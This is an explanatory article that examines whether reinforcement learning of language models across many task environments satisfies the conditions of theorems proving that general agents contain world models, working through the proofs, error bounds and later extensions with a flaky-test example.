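# Does reinforcement learning across many environments meet the conditions of world-model theorems?

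## The argument from many training tasks to a world model

World-model theorems are about agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue goals. They give conditions under which an agent that succeeds at enough goals must have a predictive model of its environment, one that an outsider could recover from the agent's choices alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved the main theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025). An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) covers agents that adapt to changes in how their environment works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment.

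In the same years, developers of language models turned to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on large collections of tasks in mathematics, programming and tool use. If that training produces the competence that the theorems assume, it follows by proof that the resulting systems contain world models, without anyone having to inspect the networks. The argument therefore depends on whether the training meets the theorems' conditions.

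The theorems address an old dispute in AI about whether an intelligent agent needs a model of its environment. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, meaning that an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without any internal representation of its environment. Later "model-free" agents, which have no separate component for predicting what comes next, did well across a wide range of tasks and seemed to support his view. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that handles many long tasks cannot avoid having a model, because its policy already encodes one, whether or not a designer put it there.

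### Policies, rewards and transition probabilities

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a maintenance robot that has to repair a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *state* at any moment is where the robot and the engineer are and what condition the machine is in. When the robot takes an *action*, the next state depends partly on chance. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

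Suppose the repair takes five operations, each of which works 90% of the time. All five then succeed about 59% of the time. If the robot would find the engineer 70% of the time, and has time for only one of the two plans, it should look for the engineer. If each operation instead works 95% of the time, the repair succeeds about 77% of the time, and the robot should attempt the repair. A five-point difference in the reliability of each operation changes which choice is right, so a record of good choices carries information about the probabilities.

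A *policy* is a rule that returns an action for each situation. A *goal-conditioned policy* also takes a goal as input, so the same robot can repair a machine or clean a kitchen depending on the goal it is given. The environment in the theorems is a *controlled Markov process*, which consists of states, actions and fixed transition probabilities, with no reward. A *reward* is a number that a trainer assigns to behaviour, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that received high rewards.

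A *world model*, in this literature, is an approximation of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. For the robot, it could be a table that gives each repair operation a 0.9 probability of working, accurate to within 0.03. Much writing about language models also applies the term to a network that represents the present state, such as which machine is broken. Richens and colleagues use a narrower sense, which requires predicting what an action will bring about.

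### From predicting text to acting through tools

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers. Developers build it in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as cloning, meaning that the model imitates whoever wrote the text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then imitates a smaller set of worked demonstrations.

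Reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed at a task rather than to imitate examples. Earlier, a second network trained on human preferences scored the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, replaced that network with a checking program and introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In *DéjàQ*'s (2026) definition, the reward is one or zero, and the program may compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run code against a test suite. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by skipping demonstrations and training a pretrained model only on rewards for correct answers and correct format.

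In this kind of training, the model receives a problem and writes an answer. Each token is added to the text deterministically, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat one-answer training as a degenerate decision process with a single step. This process has no uncertain transition probabilities for the model to learn.

*Agentic reinforcement learning* adds an environment outside the text. The model calls a search engine or edits a file, reads the result, and may repeat this for many turns before it receives a reward. *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a setup in which the model sees observations but not the full state, its tool calls may change the environment, and a program returns pass or fail at the end of the episode. Developers package the tasks, the tools or simulator, and the checker as a *training environment*.

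Recent recipes put these pieces in different orders. After fine-tuning, the open model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) went through reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, then on software engineering, then on human preferences. Its training covered 21 environments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages, with mathematics-style reasoning and coding before three kinds of agent work. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained separate specialists in six domains, trained a single model on their output, and then ran reasoning, agent and preference training together. This post-training cost more than a tenth as much as pretraining.

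### One training episode

*DeepSeek-V3.2* illustrates a single episode with a trip-planning task. An automated agent had filled a database with travel data and written the search tools and the checker.

The task is to plan a three-day itinerary starting from Hangzhou, with no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction used twice. Some conditions depend on others. For example, if the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, the day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The tools list a city's hotels, restaurants and attractions, look up transport between cities, and submit the final plan.

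The current version of the model then makes a group of separate attempts, say eight, which differ because it samples its tokens at random. In one attempt, the model may choose an expensive hotel, find that the restaurants nearby break the budget, and switch to a cheaper hotel. In another, it may submit a plan that uses the same restaurant twice. The checker tests each submitted plan against the conditions, which is quick even though finding a plan that satisfies them all is hard.

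Suppose that two of the eight plans pass. The average reward is then 0.25, so each passing plan scores 0.75 above the average and each failing plan scores 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens in the passing plans more likely and those in the failing plans less likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much at once. DeepSeek also adjusts the reward for length and language consistency. If all eight plans had failed, each would have scored exactly the average, and the group would have provided no training signal. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in a hundred attempts. The process repeats with new prompts for thousands of steps.

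In the trip-planning task, the tools only read the database. In DeepSeek's code-repair tasks, the model changes the files of a real software project, and the project's tests serve as the checker. In both cases, the training update depends on whether the end result passes, and the model gets no reward for correctly predicting what a tool will return. Even the imitation stage can leave out such prediction. *Rufus-Air* gave zero weight during fine-tuning to the text that tools return, so the model never practised producing it. If these stages of training lead a model to represent the effects of its actions, they do so indirectly, because the model needs that representation to succeed at the tasks.

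### The four premises

Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can minimize its regret across a variety of training tasks only by learning an implicit world model. *Regret* here is the fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal falls short of the best achievable chance. Applying this argument to language models requires four premises.

1. Training rewards success at many goals.
2. Those goals take many steps.
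3. The resulting competence covers the goals that the theorems need, including goals on which nobody trained the model.
4. The setting in which the model acts fits the theorems' picture of an environment.

Therefore the trained model contains a world model.

The number of goals matters because a policy for a single goal reveals very little about the environment. A robot that only ever has to find the engineer can do so perfectly with a policy that contains no information about the machine. The number of steps matters because, as Richens and colleagues prove separately, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal even if none of the transition probabilities can be usefully estimated from its policy. Such an agent may be able to choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is.

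These two premises describe what developers do, and they are true in a loose sense. DeepSeek alone generated more than 1,800 environments for general agent tasks, and code repair takes many actions. But the theorems require a low failure rate on particular goals, not just varied and long tasks, and reward earned on one collection of tasks does not establish a success rate on another. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about coverage, which has to connect training reward to success on the theorems' goals.

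Assuming competence at untrained goals could also make the argument circular. Richens and colleagues' conference poster, *General agents need world models*, shows training on simple tasks leading to a world model, which then leads to generalization to novel tasks. If the argument assumes competence at untrained goals, generalization is both a premise and a conclusion. But the proof does not need competence at every goal. A small set of simple either-or goals is enough, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets would work too. If the training tasks include such a set and the model masters it, the argument does not have to assume any generalization, and the world model may help explain success on other tasks. If the training tasks do not include such a set, experiments have to show that the model's competence extends to one. That transfer is then evidence for the world model, and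 it would be a mistake to also count it as something the world model explains.

The 2025 theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent sees the whole state. Agentic training departs from the last assumption, since Zhang and colleagues and *ProgAgent* both describe a model that sees only part of the state.

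A false premise would leave the conclusion unsupported, but the conclusion could still be true. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have a good world model and still fail at its goals, for instance because it plans badly. In a small experiment, they recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the average failure rate was low.

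### Containing a world model and using one

The theorems concern the finished policy. Richens and colleagues prove their result for any agent that meets the condition on its failure rate, whatever its architecture or origin, so the result would also apply to a hand-programmed robot that met the condition. Saying that reinforcement learning "triggers" such a theorem can only mean that the model meets the theorem's conditions after training. Some or all of the world model may have formed earlier, during pretraining.

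Conant and Ashby (1970) made a similar claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, where they argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that such a regulator follows a deterministic policy, which might prescribe the same action in every state.

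In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth raises another objection that also applies to the newer results. On his reading, Conant and Ashby prove only that a good regulator behaves the same as one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator need not work out the state internally. Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding conditions. One of them, which anticipates the argument from many tasks, is that the regulator must store information before it learns which of many "games" it will play. If storing more information carries a penalty and the range of games is rich enough, what it stores must amount to a full set of probabilities for the states of the system.

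The 2025 theorem gives no such account of what happens inside the agent. Its proof presents the policy with pairs of alternatives and records which one the agent chooses, much as an observer could estimate how reliable the robot's repairs are by noting when it gives up on the machine and leaves to find the engineer. This shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to make predictions. A robot could consult an enormous table, computed in advance by somebody else, that lists the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from the robot's choices, even though the robot never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

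An auditor who wants to extract the world model and check an agent's plans against it needs only the information. But the last arrow on the poster, from world model to novel tasks, also requires the agent to be able to compute with the model. In principle, a world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, but an agent that can't do that computation gains nothing from it.

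The theorem can rule out a trivial model, unlike another recent descendant of the 1970 result. Richens and colleagues measure the recovered model against the true transition probabilities, so a low enough failure rate on long enough goals rules out a trivial one. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The paper adds that these beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the regulator, and that the model may be trivial.

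## What the theorem about general agents assumes and proves

Richens and colleagues prove their main result for an agent that meets a fixed standard of competence in a simple kind of environment. The theorem bounds the error in the transition probabilities an observer can recover from the agent's choices. The bound tightens as the agent's goals get deeper and as the agent fails less often.

### The environment and the agent

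The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that its transition probabilities are fixed, that every state can be reached from every other, and that at least two actions are available. The agent can therefore return to any state as often as it likes and try the same action with the same odds each time. A software sandbox, an isolated computer where code can run without affecting anything outside, may satisfy these assumptions. It does not if the agent can delete a file that nothing in the sandbox can restore, because no sequence of actions then leads back to the states in which the file existed.

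The agent can use the full history, including the current state, to choose an action. It needs the history because a goal may require one action on the first visit to a state and a different action on the second. Its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action, and a single query shows what the agent would do. Later versions of the theorem, including *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), allow the agent to choose partly at random.

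### Goals built from Now, Next and Eventually

The simplest goal consists of a set of acceptable situations and a time. A situation is a state, an action or a combination of the two. The time is Now (the current step), Next (the step after it) or Eventually (any later step, with no deadline). An example is "Eventually run the test". The notation comes from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

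Simple goals combine into sequences, in which the agent must meet each sub-goal before it turns to the next. One such sequence is "eventually run the test, and in the next step see it pass". If the first run fails, the agent fails the whole sequence, and rerunning the test can't change that. Without this rule, the agent could rerun the test until it passed, so it would be certain to succeed as long as a pass was possible, whether each run had a 70% or a 1% chance of passing.

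An either-or goal combines sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, "Fix two bugs in either order, then run the tests" is a choice between two sequences of three sub-goals each. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence, so this goal has depth 3.

The competence condition covers every goal that anyone could build this way up to a maximum depth n. For each of them, from the agent's starting state,

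the agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable chance.

The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible policy. If that policy would achieve a goal 5% of the time, an agent that achieves it 4.5% of the time meets the condition with δ = 0.1. But an agent that always fails at even one achievable goal has δ = 1, however well it does on the others. The agents in the 20-state experiment failed in this way, so the theorem placed no limit on the errors there.

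Theorem 1 concerns an agent that meets the condition with a failure rate δ below 1. Let P be the true value of any one transition probability. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.23 when n = 10 and about 0.07 when n = 100. Raising δ to 0.9 with n = 100 increases the bound to about 0.21. An observer doesn't know P in advance, but P(1 − P) is never larger than 0.25, so with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 the error cannot exceed 0.075 for any transition.

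### How a flaky test gives away its pass rate

The proof uses goals that require the agent to bet on an outcome. Suppose a sandbox contains a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and each run passes independently with probability 0.7. The agent's goal is to write "low" or "high" to a file and then run the test ten times. If it wrote "low", at most k runs must pass. If it wrote "high", more than k must pass.

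The agent cannot change how often the test passes, so only its first action matters. That action shows which outcome the agent treats as more likely. Goals of this form are the proof's *diagnostic goals*. Any two distinct actions could replace writing "low" and "high", which is why the theorem assumes at least two actions. The chances for values of k near the middle are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k passes | Chance of more than k passes | Failure rate from betting on the less likely side |
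|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A perfect agent writes "high" for every k up to 6 and "low" from 7 onwards. An observer who has never seen the test run can find this switching point and divide 7 by 10 to estimate the pass rate as 0.7. With ten runs, a perfect agent would switch at the same place for any pass rate between roughly 0.64 and 0.74, so the exact match with the true rate is partly luck.

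An imperfect agent may bet on the less likely side. Its chance of success is then at most the chance of that side, so its failure rate on the goal is at least the figure in the last column. With δ = 0.1, the agent can't make any of these mistakes and must switch at 7. With δ = 0.4, it can make exactly one. At k = 7 it may write "high", which succeeds 38% of the time, when "low" would have succeeded 62% of the time. It then switches at 8, and the observer estimates 0.8. At k = 6 the wrong bet would give a failure rate of at least 0.46, which is over the limit.

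Suppose an agent acts as though the test passed 90% of the time. It will write "high" at k = 8 and lose 85% of the time on a bet that it could have won 85% of the time. Its failure rate is then at least 0.82, so an agent with δ = 0.4 can't act on a belief this wrong.

### From the switching point to the bound

The general argument replaces the test with any transition and the ten runs with N attempts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* restates the best strategy as repeatedly returning to the transition's starting state and taking the action again. Each pattern of r successes and N − r failures then has probability P^r (1 − P)^(N − r). Adding the probabilities of all patterns with r successes gives the binomial probability of r successes in N independent attempts. The best achievable chance of "at most k" is therefore the binomial probability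 of at most k successes.

The observer raises k from zero and looks for the first value, k*, at which the agent changes from "more than" to "at most". The agent made two choices there. It took "more than" at k* − 1 and "at most" at k*, and neither choice may cost more than δ allows. It follows that the chance of k* or fewer successes and the chance of k* or more successes must each be at least

(1 − δ) / (2 − δ).

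For a perfect agent this is one half, so k* is the median of the distribution. It falls to 0.47 for δ = 0.1, to 0.375 for δ = 0.4, and to 0.09 for δ = 0.9. A larger failure rate allows k* to be further from the median.

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how much probability can lie far from an average. Since at least that much probability lies on each side of k*, k* can be at most √(N P(1 − P) / (1 − δ)) attempts away from the average number of successes, NP. Dividing by N gives the estimate P̂ = k*/N, with an error of at most √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))).

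For the flaky test with ten runs and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.15, even though the table shows that such an agent cannot misplace the switch. The inequality holds for every value of P, N and δ, but it is loose for good agents. A second calculation in the proof shows that when δ is small and N is large, the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√N plus a term in 1/N. A perfect agent's switching point is never more than one attempt away from the average, so with fifty runs the estimate is accurate to within 0.02, while the general formula guarantees only 0.065.

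### Depth is about twice the number of attempts

The formula with N uses the number of attempts, while the formula in the theorem uses the goal's depth n, which is its number of sub-goals. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for reaching the right state and taking the action and one for the outcome. The opening action adds one more to the total. Ten runs of the flaky test therefore make a goal of depth 21, and N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. The appendix to the 2025 paper and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* both give this count. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 into the first formula produces the 2 and the n − 1 in the theorem.

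It is easy to go wrong here, because the letter n stands for depth in the theorem and for the number of attempts in much of the proof. Someone who reads n = 100 as a hundred runs of the test overstates what the theorem delivers. Depth 100 has room for 49 runs, and depth 10 for only four. (The formula in effect credits depth 10 with four and a half, so the bound of 0.23 should strictly be 0.24.)

Depth also doesn't count most of what an agent does. Getting the sandbox ready for another run might take one command or two hundred, but with "eventually" it is a single sub-goal either way.

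### Long goals, rare events and certain outcomes

At depth 100 and δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.21, even though an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 may achieve goals only a tenth as often as it could. The bound is this tight because wrong beliefs lead to much higher failure rates over long series of attempts. If the test runs ten times, betting on at most 6 passes gives a failure rate of 0.46. If it runs a hundred times, the share of passes will almost certainly be closer to 0.7, so betting on at most 60 passes gives a failure rate of about 0.98, which exceeds even the permissive limit of 0.9. At depth 1,000 and the same δ, the bound falls to about 0.06.

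The theorem does not imply that a mediocre agent must have an accurate model, because keeping the failure rate to 0.9 at depth 1,000 may be much harder than keeping it to 0.1 at depth 10. For example, an agent that makes a fatal error in one run out of a hundred completes 499 runs without one only about 0.7% of the time, so it fails the condition even if all its bets are right.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove a related limit for memoryless policies, which choose each action from the goal and the current state alone. If such a policy is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some deep enough goal on which it fails by more than δ. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is futile to seek uniform guarantees over all goals. Their proposition doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the agents in the 2025 theorem have memory. But Theorem 1 itself implies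 much the same limit. If an agent kept to any fixed failure rate below 1 at every depth, the error bound would shrink to zero and its policy would determine every probability exactly. An agent whose choices reflect even slightly wrong probabilities can therefore meet the condition only up to some finite depth.

Rare events can be missing from the model. Suppose that a command corrupts the project once in a hundred uses. At depth 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of corruption, so an estimate of zero is within the bound. On short goals, even a perfect agent's choices don't reveal the risk. Over 49 uses the command most likely never does any damage, so the agent bets on "at most zero" just as it would if damage were impossible. The bet changes only at 69 uses, which is a goal of depth 139. An agent with δ = 0.9 can keep treating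 the damage as impossible for up to 238 uses. The theorem therefore allows a general agent to be ignorant of the rare failures that a safety auditor might most want to find in its model.

When an outcome is certain or impossible, P(1 − P) is zero, so the bound is also zero at any depth and failure rate. If a test always passes, "at most k" can never win for any k below the number of runs. An agent that bet on it would have a failure rate of 1, so an agent held to any lower limit must write "high" every time. The observer then correctly estimates a pass rate of 1, and needs only a single run, at depth 3, to do so.

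This case matters for software, where many commands give the same result every time. The observer's estimate is exact, but the observer can't tell that it is, because a perfect agent facing ten runs would make the same choices for any test that passed more than about 93% of the time. The estimate is also exact only if it is calculated as k*/N. The published pseudocode first subtracts half an attempt from k*, which with ten runs would give 0.95 for a test that always passes.

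The condition becomes far stricter if the whole environment is deterministic. A deterministic agent then achieves a given goal either every time or never, so its failure rate on any achievable goal is 0 or 1. To keep that rate below 1 on every achievable goal, it has to succeed at all of them. The formula gives an exact model for δ = 0.9 in such an environment, but any deterministic agent that meets this bound also meets δ = 0.

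### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only goals they must reach in the step right after their first action, such as "see the test pass in the next step". Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic. They prove that knowing a myopic agent's policy, even an optimal one, does not narrow down any transition probability.

Suppose the agent can run the flaky test alone or as part of the full suite, and it runs the test alone. An observer learns only that the test is at least as likely to pass alone as in the suite. The pass rates could be 0.7 alone and 0.6 in the suite, or 0.2 and 0.1. They could also be equal, and the proof relies on this case. If all actions had identical effects, every choice would be optimal, so any record of choices would be consistent with optimal behaviour, whatever the shared probability. A record of myopic choices therefore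 cannot exclude any value from 0 to 1 for the probability of a given transition.

The choices still show that the test passes no more often in the suite than alone, but they only rank the actions and don't give estimates of the probabilities.

The diagnostic goals avoid this limit by comparing two outcomes of the same action. In the one-run version, the agent writes "low" if it expects the test to fail and "high" if it expects a pass, and its choice shows whether the pass rate is above or below one half. More runs give a more precise estimate of the rate. An immediate goal can't set up this comparison, because the agent chooses only which action to take, and it achieves the goal "either pass or fail in the next step" whatever happens.

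In a summary for general readers, Richens and colleagues say their discovery implies "no capability without understanding". The phrase fits agents that are competent at goals for which probabilities matter. It is not literally true of all agents, because Theorem 2 shows that a myopic agent can be perfectly capable at everything it attempts without encoding any probabilities.

### How few goals the proof needs

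The number of goals covered by the condition in Theorem 1 grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The proof uses very few of these goals. For each transition, it needs about as many diagnostic goals as there are attempts, one for each value of k. An observer could use fewer queries by starting with the middle value of k and halving the range each time, which takes about four queries for ten attempts.

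The diagnostic goals are also more complex than they look. In the formal language, "at most 6 passes in 10 runs" is a choice among 848 sequences, one for each order of passes and failures that satisfies it. A later proof needs only choices between two sequences.

The observer also has to repeat the procedure for every transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each with its own small family of diagnostic goals. An agent that did well on all these families would encode a complete model even if it failed at every other goal. But the inequalities for each transition involve only that transition, so doing well on the goals for the flaky test limits the error for that test and not for the rest of the sandbox.

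## Versions of the theorem that fit trained agents better

Reinforcement learning does not produce the kind of agent that the 2025 theorem describes. Theorem 1 assumes a failure rate below 1 on every goal, a deterministic policy and a fully visible environment. Training raises a model's average reward over a set of tasks, but the model can still fail completely at some of them. It samples its tokens at random, so it may act differently when given the same goal and history twice. It also receives only the output of its tools, not the whole state of the sandbox. Later results drop the theorem's assumptions but usually reach weaker conclusions.

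### Agents that fail completely at some goals

Richens and colleagues tested how much the worst case matters. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which most transitions were impossible, and trained agents on records of random exploration. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. For each amount of training, they found the greatest depth n at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04, then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the proof's procedure.

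Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. The average error still fell roughly as one over the square root of n, the same rate as in the theorem, so an agent that could handle goals four times as deep yielded a model with about half the average error.

This is a measurement in one small environment, not a proof. The training data were also unusually helpful, because random exploration tends to try every action in every state, while a model trained for reward mostly repeats what has worked.

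### Policies that choose partly at random

Santiago Cifuentes proved a version for randomized policies in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. An observer records the probability of each choice the agent makes. In the flaky-test goal, where the agent writes "low" or "high" and then runs the test ten times, it might write "high" 80% of the time at k = 5. The chance of more than five passes is 0.85, so the agent succeeds 71% of the time out of a possible 85%, a failure rate of about 0.16 relative to that maximum.

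The theorem requires a failure rate δ below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its opening action achieves any of the diagnostic goals at least half as often as a perfect agent would, whatever the pass rate of the test. Its failure rate therefore never exceeds 0.5, even though its choices carry no information. A deterministic agent can't do this, which is why the 2025 theorem still gives a useful bound at δ = 0.9, but that bound doesn't apply to agents that randomize.

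Below one half, the agent has to lean towards the likelier side whenever the odds are clear enough. If one side has a chance greater than 1/2 + δ/(2(1 − δ)), the agent must give it more than half of the probability. The threshold is 0.56 for δ = 0.1 and 0.83 for δ = 0.4. As before, the observer divides the value of k at which the agent's preference switches by the number of attempts N, which gives an estimate P̂ with

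|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For a hundred runs of the flaky test, the bound is about 0.07 when δ = 0.1 and 0.11 when δ = 0.4, compared with 0.05 and 0.06 for a deterministic agent. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

### A low failure rate on average

That theorem still requires the agent, randomized or not, to keep its failure rate below δ on every goal. Aran Nayebi removes this requirement in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. His theorem for fully visible environments assumes only that the agent's average failure rate is at most δ̄ on diagnostic goals whose transition and value of k are drawn at random, with every combination equally likely.

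The proof starts from a single bet. Let m be the amount by which the likelier side's chance exceeds one half, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the other side. Its failure rate on that goal is then exactly

w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

At k = 5 in the ten-run goal, the likelier side has a chance of 0.85, and an agent with a failure rate of 0.05 can pick the wrong side only 6% of the time. At k = 7 that chance is 0.62, and an agent with the same failure rate can pick the wrong side 13% of the time. The closer the two sides are to equally likely, the less the failure rate shows about which side the agent chose.

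Nayebi therefore separates confident bets from near coin flips with a margin γ, which can be any number between 0 and 0.5. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" over all values of k, subtracts one half, and divides by N. Averaged over all transitions, the error of this estimate is at most

2t × (average of √(P(1 − P)/N)) + δ̄/c, plus a term of order 1/N,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

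Suppose every transition were like the flaky test, with P = 0.7, and let N = 100 (depth 201), γ = 0.25 and δ̄ = 0.05. Limited depth contributes about 0.16 to the bound. This part covers the values of k for which neither side has a 75% chance, where the agent can bet either way and lose little. The proof uses an inequality that allows for about 16 such values, but an exact count for this test gives six, so 0.16 is a loose bound. Regret contributes 0.05 divided by two thirds, or 0.075. This part covers the confident bets, where the average failure rate limits how often the agent can be wrong.

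The total bound is about 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for a deterministic agent that kept its failure rate to 0.05 on every goal. More depth closes only some of this gap. With 10,000 runs, the part from limited depth falls to 0.016, but the part from regret is still 0.075. A larger γ would reduce the regret part, but never below δ̄.

### What a low average can hide

The part of the bound that doesn't shrink reflects an error that an agent can really keep. Suppose an agent acts as though the flaky test passed 75% of the time when the true rate is 70%, and each of its goals involves a thousand runs. It writes "high" for every k up to 749, although "low" is the better choice from 700 onwards. It therefore chooses wrongly on 50 of the 1,001 goals, and its average failure rate is about 0.04. With more runs the average approaches 0.05 and stops there, because the agent always chooses wrongly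 on about one goal in twenty. This agent can therefore meet a condition on average competence with δ̄ = 0.05 at any depth and still keep its false belief.

Requiring competence on every goal would rule this agent out. At k = 749 it bets on more than 749 passes in a thousand, which almost never happens, so its failure rate on that goal is above 0.999. Requiring competence on every goal forces the error towards zero as goals get deeper, while requiring it only on average can leave a fixed error.

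An agent with a low average failure rate over transitions can also be ignorant of particular parts of the environment. In the 20-state environment, an agent that lost every bet on 100 of the 2,000 transitions and bet perfectly on the rest would have an average failure rate of no more than 0.05.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can still have a low average failure rate. From any state, the probabilities of an action's possible results add up to 1, so with 20 states the average transition probability is 0.05. Suppose an agent always bets on "at most k". For a transition with probability P, it is wrong only when k is below the typical number of successes, and its average failure rate over all values of k is less than P. Averaged over all transitions, its failure rate is therefore less than 0.05. The estimate recovered from this agent is zero for every transition, which is consistent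 with the theorem because those estimates are off by only 0.05 on average. In an environment with thousands of states, the agent's average failure rate would be far lower.

So a low average failure rate is evidence of a world model only if it is well below the rate an agent would get by always giving the same answer on the same goals. In his results for partly visible environments, Nayebi guards against this problem by requiring each of the two answers to be clearly right in some minimum share of cases. His theorem for fully visible environments has no such requirement.

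### Agents that see only part of the environment

Cifuentes proves that his bound for randomized policies holds unchanged under partial observation, even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart, as long as the goals still refer to the true state. For example, if the sandbox hides the output of the flaky test, the agent can still write "low" or "high", run the test ten times, and succeed without learning that it did.

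In the proof, the agent moves at random after its opening choice. The goals have no deadline and every state is reachable from every other, so an agent moving at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. A blind agent therefore has the same best achievable chance of success as one that sees everything. Cifuentes notes that the core goals only require an agent to tell which event is likelier when it moves at random, not to move intelligently around the world. He adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. In practice, developers limit the length of training episodes, and an agent that wandered at random would not do well under such limits.

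The theorems concern a narrow kind of competence. An agent that navigates badly could still pass every diagnostic goal, given enough time, as long as it knew the transition probabilities. A blind agent could not learn these by observation, so it would have to get them some other way. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

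Nayebi uses goals about observations. Given a history of actions and observations, the agent must bet on whether some event will occur in the observations that follow a fixed sequence of actions. If its average failure rate on these bets is low, it must usually pick the likelier side when the odds are clear. But Nayebi also proves that the probabilities cannot always be recovered from such bets, even if the agent always bets perfectly.

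A variant of the flaky test shows why. Suppose a hidden fault is either present or absent when the session begins, and the test then passes every time or fails every time. Rerunning it gives no new information. A perfect agent bets on a pass whether the probability that the fault is absent is 0.6 or 0.9. A longer sequence of runs doesn't help, because every event the agent could bet on is certain, impossible, or as likely as the presence or absence of the fault. In the 2025 proof, the observer could find the pass rate by varying the number of passes because each run was independent of the others.

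Nayebi recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a lottery instead. The agent can bet on the event, or on an independent draw that wins with a known probability λ. At λ = 0.75, a perfect agent takes the lottery if the test passes with probability 0.6 and bets on the test if it passes with probability 0.9. The observer repeats the offer at K evenly spaced values of λ and takes the share of offers on which the agent preferred the event, using probabilities if the agent randomizes. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most

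2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten values of λ, the typical error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent, but this bound rises quickly with the average failure rate δ̄. At δ̄ = 0.05, it allows a typical error of 0.32, which is too large for the model to be much use. Guaranteeing a typical error below 0.1 would require δ̄ to be less than 0.005.

Episode resets could replace the lotteries in some settings. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the 2025 theorem to partial observation, assuming that episodes can restart. Restarting allows repeated probing from the same history, so an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode how its observations respond to its actions. Many training environments do reset between episodes, but the result concerns optimal agents, and no trained model is optimal on a class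 of goals that rich.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent that can't see the whole state may need information from earlier in its history. Suppose an agent may or may not have changed a configuration file forty steps ago, and its latest observation is the same either way. A test passes 90% of the time with the change and 10% of the time without it. An agent whose choices don't depend on the change has to bet on the same test result in both cases. If it bets on a pass, it succeeds 90% of the time with the change, which is the best possible rate, but only 10% of the time without it, when betting on a fail would succeed 90% of the time. Its failure rate, measured as the shortfall relative to the best possible success rate, averages about 0.44 over the two cases.

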